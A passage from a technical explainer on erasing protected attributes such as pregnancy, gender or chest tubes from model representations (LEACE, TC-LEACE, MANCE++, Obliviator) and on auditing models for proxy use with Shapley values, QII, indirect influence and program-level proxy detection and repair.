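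Avitan and colleagues instead limit how much the eraser may reduce accuracy on a second task, then measure how much of the attribute is left. They tested 13 language models, using gender as the attribute and profession as the task. When profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance for three models and Obliviator for none. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ did so for 12 models and Obliviator still for none.

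These results probably understate the remaining leakage. The only probe was a small neural network, the same kind of model MANCE trains against, and a support vector machine might have found more. The researchers also seem to have chosen each method's stopping point by its results on the test data, which would make every method that works in rounds look more effective than it is.

### Why the cost rises with the association

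The clearest evidence of how much erasure harms other predictions comes from Akbari and colleagues, who erased dialect (African American or Standard American English) from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English and gave sad tweets the opposite mix. The last column gives the results when probes identified the dialect 55% of the time.

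| Happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers accuracy by about one point when dialect and sentiment are unrelated, and by almost 15 when they are strongly associated. Some loss is unavoidable when the two are associated in the population, as it was with pregnancy and nappies. In the last row, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% of those in the other. Once dialect is hidden, the error rates for the two dialects add up to at least 60%, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Accuracy fell to 57.8%, further than this limit explains. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence that the eraser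 is meant to remove.

The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on the model that produced the representations. With profession labels available, Obliviator lost much less profession accuracy on representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, than on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than an inherent link in the world. This holds for the part of the trade-off that a better model removes, but real differences between professions, such as the share of nurses who are women, don't depend on the model.

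Faces show the same pattern. Avitan and colleagues tried to erase each of 40 facial attributes without lowering average accuracy on five others by more than one point. MANCE++ met this limit for 39 attributes when the other five were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. Separating the concepts before erasing one may help. Pont and Garth report that this raised task accuracy in the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

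All of these methods try to hide Z across the whole population. If W and Z are associated, this includes hiding what the permitted answer itself reveals about Z, which is part of the reason these methods reduce performance on the permitted task.

### Hiding Z from everyone or within each group

Of the 1,000 members in the earlier example, 40 are pregnant and buy nappies, 20 buy nappies but are not pregnant, and 10 are pregnant but do not buy nappies. Suppose E consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for members who buy nappies and 0 for everyone else, and the second is 1 for members who are pregnant and 0 for everyone else. Deleting the second number would leave only the permitted answer.

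LEACE does more than that. The first number averages 0.80 among pregnant members and 0.02 among the others, so LEACE also subtracts 0.78 from it for everyone who is pregnant. Apart from a constant shift, the first number becomes:

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nappies | 0.22 | 1 |
| Does not buy nappies | −0.78 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.02, as linear guardedness requires. But among members who buy nappies, the value still shows who is pregnant, because it is 0.22 for those who are and 1 for those who aren't. The forecast is also less reliable, because the gap between a pregnant buyer and an ordinary non-buyer has fallen from 1 to 0.22, and a little noise is now enough to confuse them.

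He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that a linear score of the erased representation hides pregnancy within each group. Its average is then g₁ for buyers and g₀ for non-buyers, whether or not they are pregnant. Since 80% of pregnant members and 2% of the others buy nappies, the averages for the two are

pregnant: g₀ + 0.80(g₁ − g₀)

not pregnant: g₀ + 0.02(g₁ − g₀)

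They differ by 0.78(g₁ − g₀). Hiding pregnancy across the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score has the same average for buyers and non-buyers. The same argument works whenever

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

is not zero. An eraser that hides Z globally must therefore either remove the linear signal for the task or leave Z linearly detectable in at least one task group. SPLINCE preserves the task signal on purpose, so it always leaves some.

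The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. If an erased representation is completely independent of Z but still contains any information about W, it must reveal something about Z to a reader who knows W. This would be true even of a perfect Obliviator. The gender accuracies in the Bias in Bios table are for all biographies together, so they don't show how well a probe could predict gender among nurses only.

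If W and Z are not associated, there is no such conflict, but hiding Z globally still doesn't guarantee that it is hidden within each group. Suppose W and Z are two independent coin flips and the released number is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| W | Z | Released number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z = 1 in half of the cases with a released 1 and in half of those with a released 0, so the number alone doesn't help even a sophisticated reader guess Z. But someone who knows that W = 1 can tell from a released 0 that Z = 1. The shop will eventually know W, because it sees at the till who buys nappies.

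### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand to test what this means for a hospital that shares representations of X-rays instead of the images. The authorised task is to detect a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The protected information is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals an invasive treatment. One possible attacker is a partner hospital that knows which of its own patients have tubes and uses their data to train a classifier that detects tubes in other hospitals' patients.

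| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

About 88% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so β is 0.77. Someone who makes only the permitted inference, ranking patients by diagnosis alone, detects tubes with an AUROC of ½ + β/2 = 0.886.

The representations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. After LEACE, they passed two standard audits. In the first, a linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of 0.5, as it always does on that data. The second compared the best attack on the representations with prediction from the diagnosis alone. The attack scored 0.804 and the diagnosis alone scored 0.886, so an auditor would conclude that the representations add nothing to what the diagnosis reveals.

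The second audit can prove leakage but cannot rule it out. An attack that scores above 0.886 must be using something other than the diagnosis. A lower score is inconclusive, because the attack may be worse at inferring the diagnosis from the erased representations but still able to pick out the tubes among patients who share a diagnosis.

To check for this, He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and scored it only on pairs of patients with the same diagnosis. An attacker that learns nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis would have an AUROC of 0.5. LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.771, which left more than half of the conditional leakage in place and was still well above the 0.578 they allowed for noise.

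On the authorised task, erasure lowered a linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE had hidden the link between tubes and diagnoses from linear models without removing it, so the loss fell mainly on an honest hospital using a linear model.

Most of that loss came from one kind of comparison. The linear model's AUROC for telling patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The patients with both correspond to the pregnant buyers in the shop example, whose scores LEACE moves towards those of ordinary non-buyers.

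A hospital can roughly predict this loss before it erases anything. Suppose that the model's AUROC among patients without tubes is Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and that the model separates the diagnoses equally well among patients with tubes. After erasure, the AUROC for a treated pneumothorax against a patient with neither should be about

Φ((1 − β)x)

At an AUROC of 0.886, x is about 1.2, so the formula gives Φ(0.28), or 0.61. He and colleagues used the full formula to estimate how much LEACE's effect on comparisons between patients with and without tubes would lower the overall AUROC. They estimated a drop of 0.146, and the measured drop was 0.128.

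### Erasing within each diagnosis

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), hides Z within each task group and leaves the link between W and Z alone. It computes the covariance between E and Z separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, then removes at most two directions, one for each group. Like LEACE, it makes the smallest average squared change needed to do this. Fitting it requires labels for both W and Z, but the hospital can then apply the same formula to any new X-ray without knowing either.

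In the shop's example, TC-LEACE would leave the number for nappies unchanged. It would replace each member's number for pregnancy with the share of pregnant members in their group, which is 67% for nappy buyers and 1% for non-buyers. A reader who already knows who buys nappies learns nothing new from either number.

The table gives AUROCs for the X-rays. Except in the row for a linear attacker, the attacker was a linear model or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

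| | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear model lost under LEACE, and the conditional leakage hardly changes. LEACE had therefore reduced accuracy by hiding something the recipient was allowed to infer. An auditor who looked only at the first row would wrongly prefer LEACE. Results were similar for two other image models, though TC-LEACE's conditional leakage was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's.

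The linear attacker still beats chance after TC-LEACE because the hospital fitted the eraser on some patients and applied it to others. When He and colleagues instead fitted each eraser on the representations they were going to release, a linear attacker's AUROC in the two diagnosis groups was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The theorem predicts the leakage that remains after LEACE. A neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE, so neither eraser stops a nonlinear attacker.

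A third method, orthogonalisation, made the information it was meant to remove easier to recover. Weber and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to protect chest X-ray representations. It estimates the difference between the average representations of patients with and without the protected attribute, then subtracts that difference from the representation of each patient who has the attribute. Across three image models, it raised a neural network's AUROC for finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.80–0.88 to 0.88–0.95.

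The shop example shows how a defence can do this. Suppose E contains only the number for nappies, and therefore nothing about pregnancy beyond the permitted answer. Orthogonalisation uses each member's status from the shop's records, so it would subtract 0.78 from that number for every pregnant member. This would add information about pregnancy that E had not contained. LEACE works from E alone, so it could not add this information and would delete the number instead.

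### Weak associations and the choice of target

He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the protected information, to see how far these results depend on the strength of the association. The pairs varied in strength, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.68. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label still had an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model, and at least 91% of the conditional leakage remained. A linear attacker without the label did only slightly better than chance on new faces, at about 0.54 to 0.55.

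Here the choice between the two linear erasers mattered less. Most of the pairs were weakly associated, so global erasure did little harm to the task. Among the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss on comparisons across the protected groups. Among the third with the weakest, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance.

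The case for TC-LEACE therefore depends mostly on the X-ray results, and that evidence is weak in several ways. It concerns one task and one attribute in one hospital's data, which the researchers had explored before they fixed their hypotheses. Only 170 patients had a tube without a pneumothorax, or 34 in each test set, yet comparisons involving them make up slightly more than half of the conditional AUROC. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such patients. The study also covers only binary tasks and attributes.

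The theorem doesn't depend on any of this, and it means the shop has to decide what a recipient may know before choosing an eraser. The stock team is allowed to know who will probably buy nappies. Hiding pregnancy globally would damage its forecasts to prevent an inference the team can make anyway, so erasing within each group suits its purpose better. Marketing has no right to the forecast. If it received the output of TC-LEACE, it could still list the 60 buyers, 40 of whom are pregnant. For marketing, the shop would have to hide pregnancy globally and accept less accurate forecasts, or share nothing.

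Either choice would still need an eraser that works against nonlinear readers. Obliviator and the autoencoder are designed for the global target, and He and colleagues tested only linear erasers for the within-group one. He and colleagues recommend access restrictions and data use agreements where nonlinear attacks are a concern, until a hospital has a nonlinear version.

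## Auditing a model by feature attribution

Erasure changes a model's representations. An auditor who has to leave the model unchanged can instead use feature attribution to examine which inputs its outputs depend on. This method divides credit for a model's output among its inputs. Suppose the shop's nappy forecast averages €1.20 a member but is €2.20 for one lotion buyer. It splits the extra €1 among the inputs describing that member. The auditor repeats this for many members, and the model passes if the forbidden inputs get no credit.

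Pregnancy isn't one of the inputs to the shop's model, so there is no pregnancy feature to score at first. An auditor who knows some members' pregnancy status can add it as a column that the model doesn't use and check whether the column gets credit. The result depends on the attribution method as much as on the model.

### The Shapley value

The usual method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(T) be the model's average output when the auditor knows only the features in the set T. The features join the set one at a time in a random order, and each gets as credit the change in v when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

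φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set T that doesn't contain feature i. The credits add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.

Averaging over orders matters when features interact. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 only for people who are old and have a high income. For someone young and poor, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. If half of all people are old and half, independently, have a high income, the average output is 1/4. Whichever feature joins first lowers v from 1/4 to 0, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of −1/8.

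### A variable the model never reads

To compute v(T), the auditor has to run the model with some features missing, but a model needs a value for every input. The auditor therefore fills the gaps with other people's values and averages the outputs. The independent version of the Shapley value takes these from the whole population. The correlated version takes them only from people who share the known values:

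independent: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

correlated: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T]

Consider a model that receives x and z but simply outputs x. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and people with a given z have an average x of 0.8z. For a person with z = 1, the values of v are:

| Known features | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
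| x | x | x |
| z | 0 | 0.8 |
| x and z | x | x |

The credit for z is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins after x:

independent: ½(0 − 0) + ½(x − x) = 0

correlated: ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(x − x) = 0.4

If z is the protected attribute, the independent version does not reveal that x is a proxy for z, while the correlated version gives credit to z, which the model never uses. For a person with z = 1 and x = 0, the output equals the average, so there is no difference to explain, yet the correlated version gives z a credit of 0.4 and x a credit of −0.4.

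Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, with the correlated version, but used the independent version as an approximation because the correlated one was hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the independent version is the correct definition. In their view, an attribution should describe what happens to the output when somebody changes one input and leaves the others alone, and changing z here does not affect it.

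This is convincing if the auditor wants to know what the model reads, but the list of inputs already shows that the shop's model doesn't read pregnancy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that, in general, an attribution has no meaning until someone specifies how to change or fill in the inputs.

The correlated version does respond to proxies, but in this example z's attribution is just half the gap between the average output for people with z = 1, which is 0.8, and the overall average. The same happens in the shop if lotion purchases are the model's only input. Sixty per cent of pregnant members buy lotion, so their average forecast is about €1.76, which is €0.56 above the overall average. The added pregnancy column gets half of that gap, so for a pregnant lotion buyer, €0.28 of the extra €1 goes to pregnancy and €0.72 to lotion.

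This credit doesn't distinguish a proxy from a legitimate feature that happens to be correlated with Z. In the earlier linear example, leaving out Z raised the slope on X from 1 to 2, and averaging Z out brought it back to 1. If X and Z both have a variance of 1, the correlated version gives Z a credit of 0.5 at z = 1 under the inflated slope and 0.25 under the corrected one, so an auditor who requires zero credit would fail both models.

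### Quantitative input influence

Datta and colleagues developed quantitative input influence (QII) before SHAP appeared. The auditor first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women that a firm hires. For everyone in the data, the auditor then replaces one input with a random draw from the population, leaves the other inputs alone, and measures the change in Q:

QII(i) = Q(original data) − Q(data with input i redrawn)

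Their example is a removal company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and the model approves 20% of women. If replacing the women's gender with randomly drawn values doesn't change that share, but doing the same to their lifting ability raises it, the model is selecting on strength. A company may be able to defend a strength requirement legally as a business necessity.

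QII deliberately breaks an input's correlations with the others by redrawing it. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which applies QII to predicted film ratings, describes it as a measure of a feature's explicit use, not its use through correlated features. Datta and colleagues show how much QII misses. They trained four kinds of classifier both to predict income from census records and to predict arrests from a survey of young people. When gender was an input, its QII was between 0.012 and 0.149. Removing gender made its QII 0 by definition but hardly changed its correlation with the predictions. In the census data, the correlation was 0.213 to 0.220 with gender as an input and 0.215 to 0.218 without it. For one classifier of arrests, it rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when gender was removed.

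QII is more useful against proxies with a different quantity of interest, Q. If Q is the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, an input with a large influence on Q helps to create or reduce that gap. In an income classifier, redrawing marital status narrowed the gap more than redrawing sex did, which suggests that marital status acts as a proxy for sex. In the arrest data, redrawing drug history widened the gap between races, even though drug history is correlated with race. A lender or police force that deleted every input correlated with sex or race could therefore make its disparities worse.

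QII can also redraw several inputs together, which might expose a joint proxy. But the auditor has to choose which inputs, and a shop sells too many products to test every combination.

### Removing everything that predicts Z

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, look for proxies directly. They alter the inputs until nobody can predict Z from them, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and attribute any loss of accuracy to Z. This works even if the model never received Z, but the auditor needs to know Z for the people in the test data.

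The auditor alters one input at a time, moving each person's value towards the other group's without changing the person's rank within their own group. Suppose a pregnant member who spends more on lotion than 90% of pregnant members spends €20 a month, while a member at the same rank among the other members spends €4. The auditor assigns €12 to the members at that rank in both groups. Once this is done at every rank, lotion spending has the same distribution in both groups and no longer helps to identify pregnant members, but it still distinguishes heavy buyers from light ones. Redrawing the values at random would have destroyed that information too.

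Adler and colleagues' method worked as intended on synthetic data with a feature A and two multiples of it, B = 2A and C = −A. A decision tree classified the data perfectly with a single test on A. An audit that randomised one feature at a time found that B and C had no influence, because the tree never tests them. When Adler and colleagues removed everything that predicted B or C, accuracy fell from 100% to 53%, close to guessing.

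The same effect appeared in census data that record education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Randomising the category left 98% of a tree's predictions unchanged and randomising the number left 92% unchanged, perhaps because the tree could still use the other column. Under the indirect audit, only 65% were unchanged for either column. An auditor who used only the direct test would have thought education nearly irrelevant.

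For models that predict poorly, Adler and colleagues recommend measuring how many predictions change rather than how much accuracy is lost. On German credit data, accuracy varied erratically as they removed more of a feature, while agreement with the original predictions fell smoothly.

The indirect audit and erasure across the whole population share a problem. Pregnant members buy more nappies, so hiding pregnancy means removing the difference in nappy purchases between pregnant members and the rest, which greatly changes a legitimate stock forecast. The audit counts that change as influence of pregnancy even if the model uses past nappy purchases only to forecast future ones.

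The audit can also miss influence because it treats each input separately. Suppose the pregnant members are exactly those who buy either product A or product B but not both, and that half of the pregnant members and half of the others buy A, with the same true of B. A model that outputs 1 for people who buy exactly one of the products identifies every pregnancy. But each product is equally common in both groups, so the audit changes nothing and measures an influence of zero. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working feature by feature cannot guarantee that all influence is removed.

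### Rules for a single decision

An auditor can look for a rule that guarantees the decision instead of dividing credit among the features. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, start with all of an applicant's features and try dropping each in turn. They put a feature back if some possible applicant who matches the remaining features would get a different decision. The features left at the end guarantee the decision, because the model would decide the same way for anyone who shares them.

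Sonna and Grastien tested this on a simplified version of the German credit data with ten yes-or-no features. The model rated an applicant called Yahya a good risk, and the resulting rule included his age, savings, length of last credit, marital status and reason for borrowing, but not his gender. However, Yahya is single and wanted a car, and the data contain no single women borrowing for a car. The rule therefore applies only to men, which they count as proxy discrimination.

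They next look for a matching rule for women with the same age, savings and credit length. They find one for women who are not single, and it also leads to a good rating. They conclude that Yahya's decision was fair, although the rule behind it was a proxy for gender. This conclusion depends on which women an auditor considers comparable to a single man who wants a car, and another auditor could choose differently.

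They also prove that any audit that changes Z and leaves the other inputs alone can depend on how the model treats people who don't exist. Suppose a model's decisions never change when only gender does, and we reverse its decision for a single woman who wants a car. A test that switches gender now finds bias, because a man with the same features gets a different answer. But if no such woman exists, the original and altered models treat every real applicant identically. The independent Shapley value and QII also run models on invented combinations of features, so their results can partly depend on nonexistent people too.

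This work is a proof of concept. Its definition of a proxy is too strict for the shop because the features must imply the protected attribute with certainty, given what the auditor knows about real people. Four products that together indicate pregnancy with 97% probability would not count as a proxy. The rule about single women comes from a dataset of 1,000 people, and one more applicant could disprove it. Sonna and Grastien's definition also requires all the rules behind a decision to be biased, but they show only one rule for Yahya.

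### Impossibility results and the answers to them

Even when a model does read an input, the credit given to that input can misrepresent how much changing it would change the output. Suppose a forecast rises by €1 for each bottle of lotion a member buys, and members buy two bottles on average. A member who buys exactly two has an average forecast, so lotion gets no credit, although one more bottle would add €1. Now suppose a score is 10 for anyone who buys lotion and 0 for everyone else, and 10% of members buy it. The average score is 1, so lotion gets a credit of 9 for a member who buys 20 bottles, although buying one more or one fewer would not change the score.

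An auditor could sort out these cases by looking at other members, but that may not help with more flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit comes from its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The paper proves that for any person, any feature and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature, a rich enough class of models, such as neural networks, contains two models that respond in these two ways but in which the feature gets the same credit.

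Suppose that an auditor uses the credit to decide whether the model ignores a feature. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct verdict when it does, and sensitivity the worst-case chance when it doesn't. The theorem implies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1. The credit for a feature depends partly on the model's outputs for people very different from the one in question, and a flexible model can have whatever outputs for those people produce the required number.

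This is a worst case, and real training might avoid it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and if raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour on inputs close to the person's sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did on images.

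The proposed remedy is to skip attribution and query the model directly, changing the feature to see how the output responds. If the output can't change faster than the feature, five random queries have at least a 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when one feature changes by 5%. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries. At that rate of growth, 20 features would take about 200 million, so the method is practical for testing a suspected proxy but not for an open-ended search through a shop's catalogue.

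*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions under which attributions do help. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other people, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradient-based explanations become informative when the model's output changes slowly and smoothly. In both cases the auditor must already know that the model is simple, and no finite number of explanations removes this requirement.

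Retraining can also change which feature ranks highest. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if two features are correlated and equally important, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode, a proxy for race, and income bracket, which is correlated with postcode. One training run may rank postcode higher and the next may rank income higher, so an audit that flags the higher-ranked feature would flag one or the other by chance. Caraker and colleagues found some instability of this kind in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

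The problem occurs only when two features have nearly equal effects. With a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.05 and 0.95, the ranking flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. With effects of 1.10 and 0.90, it never flipped. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties as ties. The averages describe what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, but applicants face one particular model, whose ranking is fixed.

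### What a passed audit shows

If the independent Shapley value or QII for Z is zero, the auditor learns at most that the model doesn't respond to a column for Z. The shop's forecasting model has no such column, so it would always pass this test.

A zero from the correlated version provides more information, but still not much. For a model with a single input, it means the average output is the same for both groups. The earlier score that averages 0 in both groups would therefore pass, even though sorting members by it puts nine of ten pregnant members at the top.

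An auditor with pregnancy labels could have found this without attribution, by testing how well the score ranks pregnant members above others. Some of the more informative audits of deployed systems and language models also examine outcomes, including Sapiezynski and colleagues' study of Facebook's advertising tools and Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring decisions. Outcomes can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may treat groups differently while barely recognising them, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with salary advice.

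Research that Günther and colleagues review has shown that a model's owner can make attributions look clean, so it also matters who performs the audit. An outside auditor needs labels for Z and permission to run the model on altered inputs, and a regulator may have neither.

Even a trustworthy audit of inputs and outputs can miss a proxy that the model uses. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a retailer that sends baby advertisements to customers it infers are pregnant. To hide the pattern, the retailer also sends them to enough customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. Receiving an advertisement is then not associated with pregnancy, but one step of the program still predicts pregnancy, and an auditor would have to examine the program's intermediate steps to find that prediction.

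## Finding and removing the steps that use a proxy

In their 2017 paper on privacy, Datta and colleagues begin with Target, an American department store that was criticized in 2012 for predicting customers' pregnancies from their purchases and marketing baby products to them. A retailer with detailed purchase histories will always be able to infer pregnancy, so they ask that the system "simulate ignorance" of it, rather than trying to prevent the inference. Under this requirement, which they call use privacy, the system must either never infer pregnancy or not let the inference affect its decisions.

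### Four retailers

Datta and colleagues compare four retailers, including the one that disguises its baby advertising. We can check the comparison easily with simple numbers. Suppose every customer buys one of four equally common products. Pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or unscented lotion, and everyone else buys beer or camping gear. Half the customers in each group look at advertisements.

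| Who gets the advertisement | Reads pregnancy status | Pregnant customers reached | Others reached | Uses pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose pharmacy records show a pregnancy | Yes | 100% | 0% | Yes, explicitly |
| Buyers of vitamins or lotion | No | 100% | 0% | Yes, by inference |
| Buyers of vitamins or beer | No | 50% | 50% | No |
| Buyers of vitamins or lotion who look at advertisements, and buyers of beer or camping gear who don't | No | 50% | 50% | Yes, but masked |

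An auditor who checks the inputs catches only the retailer with the pharmacy records. Comparing the outputs across groups also catches the retailer that targets buyers of vitamins or lotion, but it misses the masked scheme, which reaches exactly the same share of each group as the harmless choice of vitamins and beer. The auditor could expose the masked scheme by looking only at customers who read advertisements, since all the pregnant ones get this one and none of the others do, but she would have to know to split the data that way. She could find it more directly by reading the program, which contains the test "bought vitamins or lotion". That test is true of exactly the pregnant customers and helps to decide who gets the advertisement.

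### Measuring proxy use

To define proxy use, Datta and colleagues divide a program into a step U and the rest of the program, which takes U's result as an extra input. The program uses a proxy for Z if U is strongly associated with Z and also influences the output. They measure the association as

association = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. H(U | Z) is the uncertainty left about U once Z is known, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is a form of normalised mutual information, and is 0 if U and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

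The influence of a step U is the probability that the program's output changes when U's result for one person is replaced with its result for someone drawn at random. This is quantitative input influence, applied to a step instead of an input. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some step has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

Suppose that U and Z are each 1 for half of all customers, and that U matches Z 80% of the time. Knowing either one leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, and the pair has 1.72 bits of uncertainty in total. The association is therefore 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16, which is low given how often U matches Z. If U affects the output only for a random half of customers, its influence is 0.25, because a random replacement changes U half of the time, and changing U affects the output half of the time.

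The association between a step's value U and an attribute Z is high only when each predicts the other. If U takes 1,024 equally common values and determines a balanced Z exactly, the pair has 10 bits of uncertainty but U and Z share only one, so the association is 0.1. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because, given enough features, the inputs together will predict almost any attribute, and a one-directional definition would find a proxy in nearly every trained model. Under their definition, if only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, a step that uses that digit counts as a proxy but the whole postcode does not.

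The thresholds need to be chosen carefully when Z is rare. In the shop, 5% of members are pregnant. If a step detected pregnancy perfectly and alone decided who got an advertisement, its influence would be only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so a threshold of δ = 0.1 would miss it. Association has a similar weakness, because Sharma's objection to testing input features with averages also applies to steps. A step that flags one in ten pregnant members and nobody else has an association of about 0.07, although everyone it flags is pregnant.

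### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

An auditor might prefer a definition that depends only on what a model outputs for each input, so that the way an engineer wrote the program wouldn't matter. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four natural conditions:

- If a model reads Z and its output depends on Z, it uses Z.
- If a model uses Z, it still does so after an engineer replaces one of its inputs with a formula that always computes that input from the others.
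- Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- If a model's inputs are independent of Z, it doesn't use Z.

The proof needs only two coin flips, X and Z, and their exclusive-or Y (1 if they differ). Consider a model that reads Y and Z and outputs the exclusive-or of the two. Its output depends on Z, so it uses Z. Adding X as an unused input makes no difference. Now replace Y with the formula that computes it from X and Z. By the second condition the model still uses Z, but its output is now

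(X xor Z) xor Z = X

The two Zs cancel, so Z no longer affects the output and the engineer can remove it. The remaining model reads X and outputs X. The third condition requires this model to still use Z, but the fourth rules that out because X is independent of Z.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the conditions to a program's text. By this test, a program that computes (X xor Z) xor Z uses Z, while one that returns X doesn't, even though both always give the same output. But the result then depends on how the engineer wrote the program, so an engineer who wants to pass the audit can rewrite the steps until none looks suspicious.

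### Detection and repair

The detection algorithm treats each expression in the program as the step U and computes its association with Z and its influence on the output. It reports each expression that reaches both thresholds and where it occurs in the program. In a decision tree, the expressions are the tests and the subtrees. In a linear model, they include the sum of any subset of the terms, so the algorithm can find a proxy made up of the first and third terms. Because it tests every expression, it finds every proxy use contained in the program's own structure. Testing so many expressions on one dataset also produces chance findings, so the researchers use statistical checks, such as confirming each finding on separate data.

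Repair replaces part of the program with a constant. For each expression inside or next to the offending step, the algorithm finds the constant that preserves the most accuracy and checks whether the substitution brings the association or the influence below its threshold. It keeps the most accurate version that passes, and repeats the search until no unacceptable proxy use remains. The process always ends, because each repair makes the program smaller and replacing the whole offending step with a constant always removes that proxy use. In the masked scheme, replacing "bought vitamins or lotion" with "yes" sends the advertisement to everybody who looks at advertisements, pregnant or not. The engineer doesn't need to retrain the model or know how it was trained.

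Datta and colleagues tried this on a model that a financial company might use to find customers with high incomes. They trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records, leaving out marital status, which they treated as the protected information. The algorithm found a strong proxy in a column called "relationship", which is essentially a more detailed version of marital status. They deleted the column and retrained. The new tree contained another proxy, which tested whether a person was 31 or younger, was of one particular sex, and had a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both about 0.1, much lower than the first proxy's but still high enough to meet the thresholds they had chosen.

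Deleting three more columns could have made the predictions much worse, and retraining might have produced another combination of columns that acted as a proxy. Instead, the repair algorithm removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

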